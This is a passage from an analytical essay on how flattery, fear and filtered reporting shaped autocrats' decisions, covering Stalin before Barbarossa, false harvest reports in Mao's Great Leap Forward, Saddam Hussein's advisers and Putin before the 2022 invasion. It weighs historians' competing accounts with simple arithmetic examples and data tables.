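If Golikov did not believe his own conclusion, this was filtering. He let Stalin read the attack plan but presented it as harmless. If he did believe it, he made an honest mistake, like Jeschonnek's first assurance about the airlift.

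Historians disagree about how much to blame Golikov. Murphy, as Steury summarises him, presents evidence that Golikov suppressed reports that did not fit Stalin's preconceptions (filtering) or altered them (distorted reporting). Meltyukhov is more forgiving. He finds the material in the March report contradictory, and says its news of talks between Britain and Germany seemed to support Golikov's conclusion. Golikov had no way of knowing which plan Germany would follow, although the correct one is easy to pick out now.

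Some of military intelligence's errors can't have been flattery. At the end of 1938 it credited Germany with 7,300 tanks, more than twice the 3,474 that Germany had eight months later, and it went on exaggerating. At the end of May 1941 Golikov reported 120 to 122 German divisions facing the Soviet Union. He made no effort to conceal this alarming number, but he also believed that 122 to 126 divisions were facing Britain. His figures therefore made Germany's main force look like half of an army with two possible targets.

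### The report of 17 June and Stalin's note

State security had its own foreign intelligence service under Pavel Fitin, and its agents included Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in the German air ministry. On 17 June Fitin's superior, Vsevolod Merkulov, sent Stalin a report, based largely on Schulze-Boysen's information, that Germany had completed all its military preparations and could attack at any time. An agent in the economics ministry supplied the names of officials the Germans had already chosen to run the economies of Moscow, Kiev and the Caucasus under occupation.

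Stalin wrote on the covering letter that Merkulov could tell his source in the air ministry "to go fuck his mother", in the translation Mallinson gives in a review of Jonathan Dimbleby's history of Barbarossa. He added, "This is no source but a disinformer."

This is the clearest case in 1941 of Stalin himself disbelieving a report. The agent was well placed and told the truth. His service passed the report up within days without adding a reassuring conclusion, and Stalin read it five days before the invasion.

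Stalin may have had reasons beyond temper for dismissing the report. It named a power station on the river Svir and vehicle repair shops in Moscow among the first targets for German bombers. These were strange places to open a surprise attack, and the Germans began instead with airfields near the border. A sceptical reader could have taken the list as a sign that someone was giving the agent false information. It was still reckless to dismiss the whole report because of a doubtful detail.

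Fitin gave a more dramatic account in a memoir written in 1970 and translated in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015). He describes a message of 16 June from Berlin and a conversation with Stalin about it the next day. He remembered that the message gave 22 June as the date of the attack. The published report contains no date for the attack, so Fitin may well have added it in hindsight.

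### What the earlier chiefs' fates taught

Golikov had good reason to be afraid in his job. By early 1940 Stalin's police had shot four men who had run Soviet military intelligence: Yan Berzin, Semyon Uritsky, Semyon Gendin and Alexander Orlov. The charges were treason and conspiracy, and had little to do with the accuracy of anyone's reports, so Golikov could not learn from these deaths which reports would make him safer.

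Ivan Proskurov, a bomber pilot, took over military intelligence in 1939 and, by Murphy's account, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. When he defended his agency to Stalin at an April 1940 conference on the war with Finland, Stalin told him that he had the soul of a naive man and not of an intelligence officer. In July, according to HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew*, another review of Murphy, Proskurov lost his post, and Golikov replaced him.

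The police arrested Proskurov in the last days of June 1941, in a purge of air force officers, and shot him that October, seven months after Golikov wrote his March report. Many retellings say that Stalin had Proskurov shot for his honesty and that Golikov learned from it, but the dates rule out the second claim. But Golikov had already seen the frank Proskurov lose his job to a more agreeable man, in a service where dismissal often led to arrest, and that was probably enough to teach him the danger of frankness. He later became a Marshal of the Soviet Union.

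Fear cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Fitin had as much to fear as Golikov did. He recalls in his memoir that Moscow summoned home almost all of its intelligence chiefs abroad in 1938 and 1939, and that many fell victim to the repression. He and Merkulov sent Stalin the warnings anyway. Fitin kept his post throughout the war and fell into disgrace only afterwards.

One likely reason is that forwarding bad news was less risky than vouching for it. Golikov had to tell Stalin what the evidence meant, and could be blamed if Stalin disliked the conclusion. State security had hardly any analysts and mostly forwarded what its agents had sent. When Stalin lost his temper on 17 June, he directed his anger at a source in Berlin.

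Soviet intelligence was also short of analysts, and the purges had replaced experienced officers with newcomers, a crude case of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Meltyukhov blames weak analysis in Moscow for letting so much German disinformation reach the Kremlin. Stalin therefore received accurate reports from state security mixed with a good deal of unreliable material, and he decided for himself what to believe.

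### Murphy, Gorodetsky and Whaley

Murphy's 2005 book focuses on fear and suppression. His main evidence is the careers of Fitin, Proskurov and Golikov and the warnings themselves, which he traces from across Europe and from Japan. Steury thinks he treats too many of them as genuine signs of attack. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, may have had nothing to do with Russia. But Steury accepts the main argument and concludes that Stalin's intelligence departments served him well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring them.

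The conclusion that the departments served Stalin well is hard to reconcile with the popular reading of Murphy, in which flatterers kept the truth from him. Murphy documents that an intelligence chief suppressed reports, but also that Stalin received dozens of good ones, which limits how much of his misjudgment the suppression can explain.

In *Grand Delusion*, and again in the *Roundtable XX-30*, the Israeli historian Gabriel Gorodetsky argues that Stalin was a hard-headed statesman who expected a peace conference by about 1942 and wanted to reach it with his new frontiers intact. In this account, Stalin thought Hitler was a bargainer like himself, so he took the army on the border as a way of applying pressure before negotiations and responded with conciliation. Anderson (2000), in a review, calls *Grand Delusion* the first study of these decisions based on thorough research in both Soviet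 and western archives.

The best support for this view is that the British made the same mistake. According to Gorodetsky, neither Churchill nor British intelligence fully grasped how likely a German–Soviet war was until the end of May 1941. They did not work in fear of Stalin's police, so people could make this error without being terrorised. But the British then changed their minds, and Stalin had another three weeks to do the same, so a reasonable misreading explains his confidence in April far better than it explains his note of 17 June.

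Gorodetsky also accepts that flattery may have played a part. He thinks Stalin's policy of appeasement discouraged the officers who assembled and analysed intelligence from judging it independently. They knew what conclusion the policy required, much as the official in the harvest example knows the governor's estimate.

Barton Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa* appeared in 1973, long before historians could use the Soviet files. Nikita Khrushchev had blamed the disaster on Stalin's refusal to heed warnings. According to *Book Reviews : Codeword Barbarossa*, Whaley argues instead that Hitler achieved surprise through deliberate deception. The Germans could not hide an army of that size, so they spread explanations for it. The most effective was that Hitler would demand territory or supplies and then issue an ultimatum. In Whaley's view, this gave Stalin a single clear but mistaken expectation,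 which helped Hitler more than confusion would have.

According to Roberts, the deception fed several of Stalin's beliefs. Stalin expected an ultimatum before any attack. Many sources told him that the German high command thought a two-front war would be suicidal. He also thought that Hitler was restraining his more aggressive generals, partly because German units had crossed the agreed line in Poland in 1939 and Hitler had ordered them back. Stalin had no agent in Hitler's inner circle who could have told him otherwise. Roberts adds that many Soviet intelligence officers, though not all, shaped their reports to fit Stalin's views.

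Some of the evidence for deception is doubtful. Murphy reprints two secret letters in which Hitler assures Stalin that the German troops in the east are there to escape British bombing, and gives his word of honour as head of state that he will not attack. Murphy found the letters in Russian publications, and no original seems to have come to light. Steury thinks they are hard to dismiss out of hand, but the case for deception is strong enough without them. The evidence for flattery also includes a dubious document, a note dated 21 June in which the police chief Lavrenty Beria praises Stalin for wisely predicting that Hitler would not attack in 1941. Writers often quote it, usually without an archival reference.

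These explanations are compatible, and the dispute is over how much weight each deserves. German deception supplied the false story, Stalin's view of Hitler made him want to accept it, and fear discouraged people like Golikov from arguing. Bar-Joseph (2018) gives more weight to Stalin's personality, in reply to the historian Geoffrey Roberts, who sees a "political rationale" in Stalin's conduct. A reviewer in ISSF's *Roundtable 10-15* objects that Bar-Joseph and his co-author Rose McDermott chose wars that began with a successful surprise. Any historian who studies only such cases will always find ignored warnings, and will not see how often a leader ignored similar warnings and turned out to be right.

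Comparing the two intelligence services helps in weighing fear against the ruler's own judgement. Stalin received the military's evidence with Golikov's interpretation and state security's evidence more or less raw, and he drew the wrong conclusion from both. On its own, this suggests that removing Golikov's interpretation would not have been enough. But Golikov had been telling Stalin for months that such reports were disinformation, so when Merkulov's report arrived, Stalin had an expert's authority for dismissing it, as Hitler later had Göring's over the airlift.

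### Would a franker adviser have changed the decision?

Suppose that in June Stalin put the chance of an attack at 20%, and the chance that Hitler was preparing an ultimatum at 80%. (The numbers are invented.) An honest count of the divisions on the border would not move him, since Hitler would need them there in either case. Then an agent reports that the attack could come at any moment. If the attack is real, a well-placed agent is very likely to hear of it, say with a probability of 90%. If Hitler is bluffing, German officers will spread the same story to make the threat convincing, say with a probability of 60%. Stalin's estimate should rise to

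$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6}\approx 27\%.$$

Another report adds little evidence if it comes from the same talk in Berlin as earlier ones. An adviser who only passed on every warning faithfully would therefore have achieved less than one might expect. A better adviser would have looked for facts that fitted an attack but not a bluff. The names of the officials who were to run Moscow and Kiev may have been such a fact, because Germany would not have needed an administrator for Moscow if it only wanted to extort grain.

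Even a 27% chance of invasion is an excellent reason to disperse aircraft and man the defences. Stalin resisted most such measures because he thought they would make war more likely. Roberts explains that Stalin believed if war came in 1941, it would come through some accidental provocation. He may have been thinking of 1914, when Russia's mobilisation led Germany to mobilise. To change his decision, an adviser would have had to change his mind about Hitler, and more intelligence about troop movements could not do that.

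Some people did argue with Stalin. Maxim Litvinov, the former foreign minister, openly attacked the policy towards Germany at a party conference early in 1941. He lost his seat on the Central Committee but survived. When Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, and Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, proposed striking the German army first, Stalin reportedly asked whether they had lost their minds and wanted to provoke the Germans. Their plan was arguably bad, since the Red Army was in no condition to carry it out. The generals also wrongly assumed that they would have several weeks to mobilise after the fighting began. So even frank advice from them would not have given Stalin an accurate picture, though he relied on them much more later in the war.

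Hitler was worse informed than Stalin. His intelligence services badly underestimated the Red Army, and Meltyukhov writes that the reports he saw were mainly those that agreed with his view of the Soviet Union as a colossus with feet of clay. In 1942 he told the Finnish commander Carl Gustaf Mannerheim that he would have called anyone crazy who said the Soviets had 35,000 tanks. He said that knowing this would have made the decision harder, but that he would have invaded anyway. With the war already a year old, he had every reason to say so, but the claim is consistent with the racial and territorial aims that had led him to attack.

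Late on 21 June, after hearing about a German deserter, Stalin finally gave some ground and let Timoshenko and Zhukov send an order to the frontier districts. It warned that a surprise attack was possible on 22 or 23 June and told the troops to be fully ready for it, but also not to respond to any provocation. The order went out after midnight, and many units had not received it when the bombing started.

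## False harvest reports in the Great Leap Forward

Stalin rejected accurate warnings in June 1941, but Mao Zedong, chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, received false reports in the autumn of 1958. His officials told him that China had grown about twice as much grain as it really had, and he based policy on that figure. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, was the deadliest in recorded history.

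Mao had few ways to check a harvest. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) explains that the state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. The press printed good news. The national statistics bureau had no field offices and took its numbers from local bureaus, which answered to local party leaders. Its former director, Xue Muqiao, recalled advising provincial statisticians to report whatever figures pleased their leaders and to keep the genuine ones in case Beijing asked.

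Mao had also made clear what he wanted to hear. Early in 1958 he attacked the premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun for "rightist conservatism", and both had to confess their mistakes openly. Pan Fusheng, the cautious party leader of Henan province, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast for the Leap, rose to the Politburo.

### From the field to Beijing

On 8 June 1958 village officials in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to 15 tonnes per hectare. China's real average for all grain that year was about 1.6. By the end of the month officials in Hebei had claimed 38, and in September Qinghai claimed 64. The highest claimed rice yield rose from 25 tonnes per hectare in July to 453 in September, or 45 kilograms per square metre. People called these record claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

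When leaders from Beijing toured the countryside, local officials staged what they saw. Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, later wrote of hearing that officials in Hubei had made peasants dig up rice from distant fields and replant it along Mao's train route.

Most of the national exaggeration probably came from more ordinary lies. A production team reported its harvest to its commune, the commune to the county, the county to the province and the province to Beijing, with other levels in between. Suppose a team harvests 100 tonnes, and each of the four officials who passes the figure up adds 23%, which looks modest beside the enormous harvests their neighbours are claiming. The team leader reports 123, the commune 151 and the county 186, and the province tells Beijing 229. One honest official makes little difference, because if the county secretary passes on 151 in good faith, Beijing still hears 186.

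The 23% figure is invented, but the result is about right. Fan and colleagues list what 22 provinces claimed to have harvested in 1958 and what they had really grown. Hunan's entries look like a mistake, since its "real" harvest is larger than any provincial harvest in the study's own data. The other 21 provinces together claimed 372 million tonnes, 2.3 times the 161 million they had grown. Shandong claimed four times its true harvest, while Jilin, which exaggerated least, claimed 13% more than it had grown. Putkaradze's comparison with Soviet harvests lacked such a record of claimed and true harvests.

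Leaders in Beijing knew that the provinces were exaggerating. On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier responsible for agriculture, gave Mao an estimate of that year's grain harvest that already allowed for inflated reports. The estimate was 425 million tonnes, and Tan guaranteed at least 375 million. The later official figure is about 200 million.

The claimed harvest of 375 million tonnes is implausible. The crop would have had to almost double from about 195 million tonnes in 1957, in a year when some 41 million workers left farming. The lower figure comes from a recalculation after the famine, when officials had less reason to exaggerate the Leap's results. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) also checked the official series by reconstructing provincial harvests from weather, soil, land area and rural population, and their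 main findings hardly changed.

If the whole country exaggerated as much as those 21 provinces, the raw claims came to about 460 million tonnes. Tan's minimum of 375 million therefore cut the claims by about a fifth, when an accurate figure would have cut them by well over half. The boss in Prendergast's model of yes-men knows how much his employees distort and corrects for it. Fan and colleagues think Mao failed to do this because of his own wishful thinking.

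### What the state took

An inflated harvest report becomes dangerous when the state uses it to set its grain levy. A 25% levy on a reported 375 million tonnes is about 94 million tonnes, which is 47% of a true harvest of 200 million. The villages keep 106 million tonnes instead of the 150 million an accurate report would have left them.

The state never collected that much. The harvest and procurement figures below are from the official series that Chinese ministries released after Mao's death. The export and death figures are from Fan and colleagues.

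| Year | Harvest (million tonnes) | Procured (million tonnes) | Share of harvest procured | Share after resale to villages | Net exports (million tonnes) | Excess deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 200 | 59 | 29.4% | 20.9% | 2.7 | about 1 |
| 1959 | 170 | 67 | 39.7% | 28.0% | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 143.5 | 51 | 35.6% | 21.5% | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 1961 | 147.5 | 40 | 27.4% | 17.5% | −4.5 (imports) | 2.1 |

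In 1958 the state procured 59 million tonnes of grain, less than a sixth of what it believed had been harvested, and the gap looked like theft by the peasants. The suspicion had some basis because local leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep grain back, as Meng and colleagues note. An honest report of a poor crop now looked like another attempt to hold back grain.

Beijing announced a 1959 harvest of about 270 million tonnes and procured 67 million, which was 25% of the announced harvest but 40% of the real one. Mao had told a party conference in Shanghai in March 1959 that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third, according to Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a review of a collection of party documents. If he meant the gross levy, the state exceeded his limit, though the announced harvest figure made it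 appear to comply.

Officials who had promised more grain than existed then searched for the shortfall. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, superiors tortured commune and brigade leaders to make them find hidden stores, and those leaders then tortured villagers. One commune secretary announced that any official who refused to join in the beatings was a rightist. Between 20% and 50% of the people in that commune died.

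Meng and colleagues cite three estimates of the national death toll: 16.5 million from the demographer Ansley Coale, 30 million from Judith Banister and 45 million from the historian Frank Dikötter. The annual deaths in the table add up to about 17 million, near the bottom of the range. They are based on official death rates, which would omit unregistered deaths. Dikötter used local party archives, and he describes their gradual opening in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010). No estimate can be exact, because each depends on how many deaths went unrecorded and how many people would have died in normal years.

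### Testing who knew

Fan and colleagues investigated whether provincial officials knew about the famine while Beijing did not. No record shows what each official knew, so they compared two flows of grain that different people controlled. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remainder to sell back to villages that were short of food. If an official knew about a famine and cared, the grain he controlled should have gone to the areas affected.

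The data cover 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966, and the estimates allow for population, urbanisation, total procurement, rainfall and fixed differences between provinces and years. The table shows what happened, on average, when a province's harvest fell 100 tonnes further below its 1955–1957 level.

| Year | Change in grain leaving the province (tonnes) | Change in grain sold back to villages (tonnes) |
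|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1959 | +4 (not significant) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not significant) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

Beijing responded to the floods of 1954 and 1956, but not to the much worse losses of 1959 and 1960. When Fan and colleagues measured the famine by official death rates instead of lost harvests, they found that in 1959 Beijing took more grain from provinces where more people were dying. Provincial officials did respond in both years, so they evidently knew about the famine. Some of them had inflated the harvest and then deceived Beijing again, saving lives by emptying state granaries to feed people without reporting it.

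This is good evidence that provincial officials knew, but weaker evidence that Beijing did not, because a government that knew about the famine and put exports and the cities first would produce much the same pattern. Fan and colleagues mention a few reports of shortages from local officials that reached Beijing in 1959. The central government told these officials to find their own solutions. Some months later they reported that the problem was under control, when it had grown worse.

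In 1960 the death rate was 54 per thousand in Sichuan and 12.3 in Shaanxi, compared with a national rate of 10.8 before the famine. James Kung and Shuo Chen proposed in 2011 that the ambition of provincial leaders explained part of the variation between provinces. Some leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. Kung and Chen found that provinces led by alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher, and that political rank alone could explain about 17% of the excess death rate.

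Those numbers are no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review's editors warn in their notice on *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023) that errors in the article may make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Before that notice, Kung (2014) had tried a stricter design in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, comparing officials ranked just above and just below the line between the two kinds of membership. He again found a gap in procurement, and it was widest near the line. That supports the argument, but China had only about two dozen provincial leaders, so very few can have been close to the line. It is plausible that ambitious officials took more grain, but how much more is unknown.

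### How honest reports could still have led to famine

Meng and colleagues explain a large part of the famine without assuming that anybody lied. They calculate that the countryside as a whole had enough food. After procurement, the 1959 harvest left rural people an average of 2,329 calories a day. They estimate the need at 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy children, and at 804 for bare survival. The survival figure looks far too low for anyone to live on for long, but the average was above the higher figure too. Mass starvation therefore required a very unequal distribution. Places that grew more food per head had higher death rates, a pattern the researchers find only in the famine years.

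Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food.

1. In a normal year region A grows 250 tonnes and region B grows 170. One year in five, both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136.
2. The expected harvests are therefore 240 and 163 tonnes. The planner wants to give all three places an equal share, which is 134 tonnes each.
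3. He sets a permanent quota of 106 tonnes for A and 29 for B, and sends the grain to the city.
4. In a normal year A keeps 144 tonnes and B keeps 141, so everybody eats well.
5. In a bad year A keeps 94 and B keeps 107. The city still gets 134.

In the bad year, the three places have 336 tonnes between them and need only 300, yet people starve in the region with the better land. This could happen even if all the reports were true, because the planner fixed his quotas before the harvest and did not change them afterwards.

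Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest planners would have expected in each of 19 Chinese provinces, based on production two years earlier and past growth. They then related death rates to the gap between that forecast and the reconstructed harvest. They attributed 32% to 43% of the famine deaths to inflexible procurement.

Fan and colleagues object that the system had been flexible enough before. In 1954, for instance, the state cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes after a flood and sent grain to the province. Meng and colleagues reply that relief in 1954 was out of proportion to the losses. Their estimates suggest that both sides are partly right, because the system adjusted badly even in ordinary years and worse during the Leap. When a harvest fell short of the forecast by a kilogram per person, rural people lost about half a kilogram of food in ordinary years and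 0.7 kilograms in the famine years.

I would treat the 32–43% as an upper limit on the effect of slow administration alone. The calculation can't distinguish planners who had not yet received the new figures from planners who refused to believe them, and Meng and colleagues say that Mao and his followers were unwilling to believe reports of low production.

### Mao before and after Lushan

Mao did receive some accurate bad news. In April 1958, before the harvest race began, the Central Committee's General Office circulated a summary of telephone reports about severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. That October, Bernstein writes, Mao expressed real concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan.

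The most damaging evidence against Mao is a remark he made at the Shanghai conference in March 1959. He said that when there was not enough to eat, it was better to let half the people die so that the rest could eat their fill. Some scholars take this as proof that he accepted mass death. Bernstein reads it as hyperbole, of a kind Mao also used about nuclear war, and points out that Mao was worrying shortly afterwards about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. Subordinates may have taken the remark more literally. Soon after the conference, a poster in Shandong claimed that Mao had ordered half the population to starve.

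On 29 April 1959 Mao wrote to officials at every level down to the production team. He told them to promise only what they could grow, and admitted that pressure from above had produced many of the lies. He assured them that honest people would not suffer for their honesty in the end.

Less than three months later, party leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, sent Mao a long letter criticising the excesses of the Leap and the false reports of high yields. According to Fan and colleagues, the letter did not mention famine. Much of it repeated what Mao himself had been saying that spring, but Mao took it as an attack on his leadership and had Peng dismissed.

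The party then began a campaign against "rightists" and applied that label to 3.65 million officials. In 1961 it conceded that 70% of the labels were wrong. The campaign gave any official who had believed the April letter a good reason to stop believing it. The state took its record share of the harvest in the winter of 1959–60, and the worst months of the famine came in early 1960.

Officials also stopped other people from telling the truth. The documents Bernstein reviews include six cases in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao or to party committees. A county secretary in Guizhou had the police hold back 100 letters. An official in the propaganda department had written one of them to Mao, describing the false figures and mass starvation. His superiors sent him to hard labour. Villagers in Shizhu walked to other counties to post their complaints.

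In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, about 1.05 million people, 14% of the population, died of hunger and violence. Local leaders hid the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. Most of the deaths occurred between October 1959 and April 1960, but the report that shocked Mao reached him only in October 1960. He blamed class enemies among the lower officials. He also sent colleagues to investigate and asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. This suggests that he no longer trusted the ordinary channels. Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent two months in his native Hunan early in 1961 before he grasped how bad things were.

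### Deceived or wilful?

Fan and colleagues argue that Mao was largely unaware of the famine until late 1960. They say he had every reason to keep the peasants alive, because they were his political base, and that he reversed most of his policies once he understood. Their best evidence is that Mao proposed in 1958 that China plant less grain, because he believed it had too much, and the sown area fell from 128 million hectares to 116 million in 1959. A leader who knew the true harvest would hardly have proposed this, even if he cared nothing for the peasants, because he needed their grain for the cities and for export.

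In *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Bernstein argues that Mao acted wilfully. By late 1958 Mao knew that the Leap's methods had caused starvation, and he recognised that officials' fear of being called rightists was a major cause. After the Lushan Conference he revived both the methods and the fear, and promoted them into the spring of 1960. He then expressed concern about abnormal deaths again, but did not apply the pressure needed to stop them. Bernstein concludes that Mao should have known what the revival would lead to and ignored the lesson to pursue his goals.

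The two accounts fit different periods. The cut in planting shows that Mao believed in a surplus in late 1958, but it is weak evidence of what he believed the following winter. By then he had written about the lies himself and had punished a minister for raising them. He may well not have known how many people were dying in Xinyang, but he knew why nobody would tell him, and that is enough to make him responsible, whether or not he intended the deaths.

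*Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (Bramall 2011) resists placing the responsibility squarely on Mao and the central leadership, though it agrees that their zealotry contributed significantly to the deaths. The gap between Sichuan and Shaanxi partly supports this view, since Mao led both provinces and so cannot explain the difference between them, although he could have stopped the campaign in every province.

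Distorted reporting did the most damage at the start. It led the government to believe in a surplus that did not exist, and so to cut planting, raise exports and set the quotas of 1959. Net exports in 1959 and 1960 came to 6.8 million tonnes, enough to feed about 36 million people for a year at Meng and colleagues' higher standard. If Mao had received honest figures in the autumn of 1958, he would probably still have pursued the communes and steel furnaces, and some people would have gone hungry, but he would have had no reason to think that China could spare the grain.

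By July 1959, Mao's own disbelief in the harvest reports mattered more than the reports themselves. He could see they were unreliable without knowing the exact harvest. According to a 2010 New Statesman review of Dikötter's book, changing course even that summer could have limited the deaths to millions. By Fan and colleagues' low estimate, about seven in ten of the deaths came in 1960 and 1961, after the Lushan conference.

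Filtered reports then hid the worst of the famine for about a year. Excess deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961, when Beijing cut procurement and imported grain, although the harvest had barely improved. The same relief a year earlier might have saved several million people, though probably fewer than the full eight million drop in deaths, since many of the weakest had already died by 1961. This assumes Mao would have acted on the news, but in the summer of 1959 he had punished the man who brought him some of it.

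## How general the pattern is

Stalin's misjudgement in 1941 and the Chinese famine are famous because they ended so badly, so they can't show how often rulers get bad advice or how much difference it makes. Suppose 100 autocrats each take a big gamble. Ten of the gambles end in disaster, and in eight of those ten the ruler's advisers had flattered him. To tell whether flattery made disaster more likely, we need to compare those ten gambles with the other 90. If advisers had also flattered the ruler in 72 of the 90, the rate is 80% in both groups, and flattery does not explain why some gambles failed.

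Few people examine the advice behind decisions that turned out well. A government's secret files usually open only after it has fallen, so the best evidence comes from regimes that lost power. Vladimir Putin's seizure of Crimea in 2014 succeeded within weeks and with few deaths, and it has prompted far fewer questions about his advisers than the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) list more disasters, from Nicholas II entering the First World War to the Argentine junta invading the Falkland Islands in 1982. They concede that there were arguments for each decision at the time. The junta, for example, had some reason to expect a muted British reaction. A longer list of disasters has the same weakness as a short one, so better evidence has to come from fuller records of what a ruler heard, or from data that include rulers who did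 well.

### Saddam Hussein's Iraq

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 gave researchers access to one of the fullest records of any modern dictatorship. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a study by American military researchers, is based on dozens of interviews with senior Iraqis and thousands of captured documents.

One general, Raad Hamdani, described a military conference on 23 December 1995. He told Saddam Hussein that Iraq could not match American air power and should replace its heavy armoured forces with light infantry trained for guerrilla war. Saddam replied that if Hamdani were right, all the officers in the room would be dead, and that since they were alive, Iraq had won the 1991 Gulf War. The other speakers had planned to say something similar to Hamdani, but they changed their reports. A couple of days later, the air force was due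 to tell Saddam that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of parts and training. Instead, it told him that its capability would grow.

Saddam ridiculed Hamdani in public but did not have him shot, and Hamdani was commanding a corps of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, when the Americans invaded in 2003. The ridicule was apparently enough to make other officers lie, although they knew that Saddam had done far worse to other people. He had dismissed his army chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, for warning in 1990 that Iraq would lose a war over Kuwait.

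Filtering was also common. In December 2002, some Republican Guard commanders had worked up the courage to tell Saddam how unready their forces were. His secretary met them first and told them, "You must make him happy," and they lied to Saddam instead.

Saddam also stopped some analysis before anybody could distort it. In late 1990 he told his advisers that he had forbidden the intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from the press, because that was his own speciality. He concluded that Americans could not bear casualties, because they had left Vietnam after 58,000 deaths, while Iraq had lost 51,000 men in one battle against Iran. He therefore thought an attack all the way to Baghdad was very unlikely. An honest count of the American troops in Kuwait would not have refuted his view of American resolve, just as an honest count of German divisions could not have settled the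 question for Stalin. The Joint Center's researchers doubt that accurate information would have saved Saddam.

Saddam was much better informed about plots. He considered a coup the greatest danger to his regime and had several secret police services watching the army. Several coup attempts failed in the 1990s, and he ruled for almost 24 years. But the precautions that protected him also ruined the army, because he restricted training exercises and even social contact among senior officers.

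The interviews need some caution because the defeated officers were talking to the Americans who had beaten them, and they had an obvious interest in blaming everything on Saddam. His own tape recordings are better evidence because the speakers did not know how events would turn out. The University of Maryland's digital archive holds nearly 200 hours of recordings from his regime. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) includes a conversation from July 1984 in which Saddam worried that his subordinates were afraid to pass bad news upwards. In another, from the spring of 1991, his son-in-law Hussein Kamil told him that Saddam's inner circle had been too scared to report the soldiers' low morale during that year's uprisings.

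The tapes therefore confirm the fear but correct the officers' account of it. Hamdani dated the time when "everyone started lying" to 1996 and 1997, but Saddam had noticed the problem at least twelve years earlier. At least one person close to him was willing to discuss it with him, yet the fear persisted.

Later research has also changed the story of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. After 1991 Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons but failed to convince the world that it had done so. Braut-Hegghammer explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that sanctions were unlikely to be lifted whether the leadership admitted more about past programmes or continued to deny them. In a lecture based on new Iraqi and United Nations sources, she describes officials disagreeing in 2002 and 2003 about what to disclose. She also found that the regime had far more trouble getting its subordinates to cooperate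 with inspectors than outsiders recognised at the time. This looks more like an ordinary badly run bureaucracy, where orders as well as reports failed to get through, than a court of terrified yes-men.

### Russia before and after the invasion of Ukraine

At the end of March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House communications director, Kate Bedingfield, said that Putin's advisers were misinforming him. She said they were too afraid to tell him how badly the army was performing and how much sanctions were hurting the economy. The Kremlin dismissed the claim, and the White House did not publish the intelligence behind it.

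This statement concerned what Putin heard after the war had begun, though people often cite it to explain the invasion. Advisers might describe a failing campaign falsely even if they had given him sound advice beforehand. The United States was also effectively at war with Russia, so it had an interest in making Putin look deluded.

Some evidence from before the invasion is public. On 21 February Russian television showed Putin asking the members of his Security Council, one by one, whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then supported making the regions part of Russia, which was more than Putin had asked for, and Putin corrected him. Naryshkin behaved much like the official in the harvest example, except that he guessed Putin's position wrong.

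There is a lot of evidence that the decision was botched, though Egorov and Sonin call it "anecdotal". Putin relied more and more on old personal connections, and he gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion he ignored public and private advice from military and foreign policy experts unless it fully supported the war. For example, early that February the retired colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok warned in a Russian military weekly that Ukrainians would fight and that Russia could not expect a lightning victory. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*, Egorov says the decision-making process shrank to a few people who "acted like yes-men".

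This evidence supports the claim that Putin consulted very few people and disregarded the rest. It is much weaker evidence that anyone around him knowingly misinformed him before the invasion. His advisers may have believed that Ukraine would collapse. American officials, who had nothing to fear from Putin, also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so his advisers could have made the same mistake without being afraid of him. The British misreading of Hitler in early 1941 supports the same caution. Russia's archives may settle the question one day, but they are closed.

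### Which officials flatter

Researchers can study public praise without waiting for archives. *Playing the Sycophant Card* (Baturo, Khokhlov and Tolstrup, 2025) measures how Russian governors under Putin and important officials under Stalin referred to the ruler and his policies in thousands of speeches.

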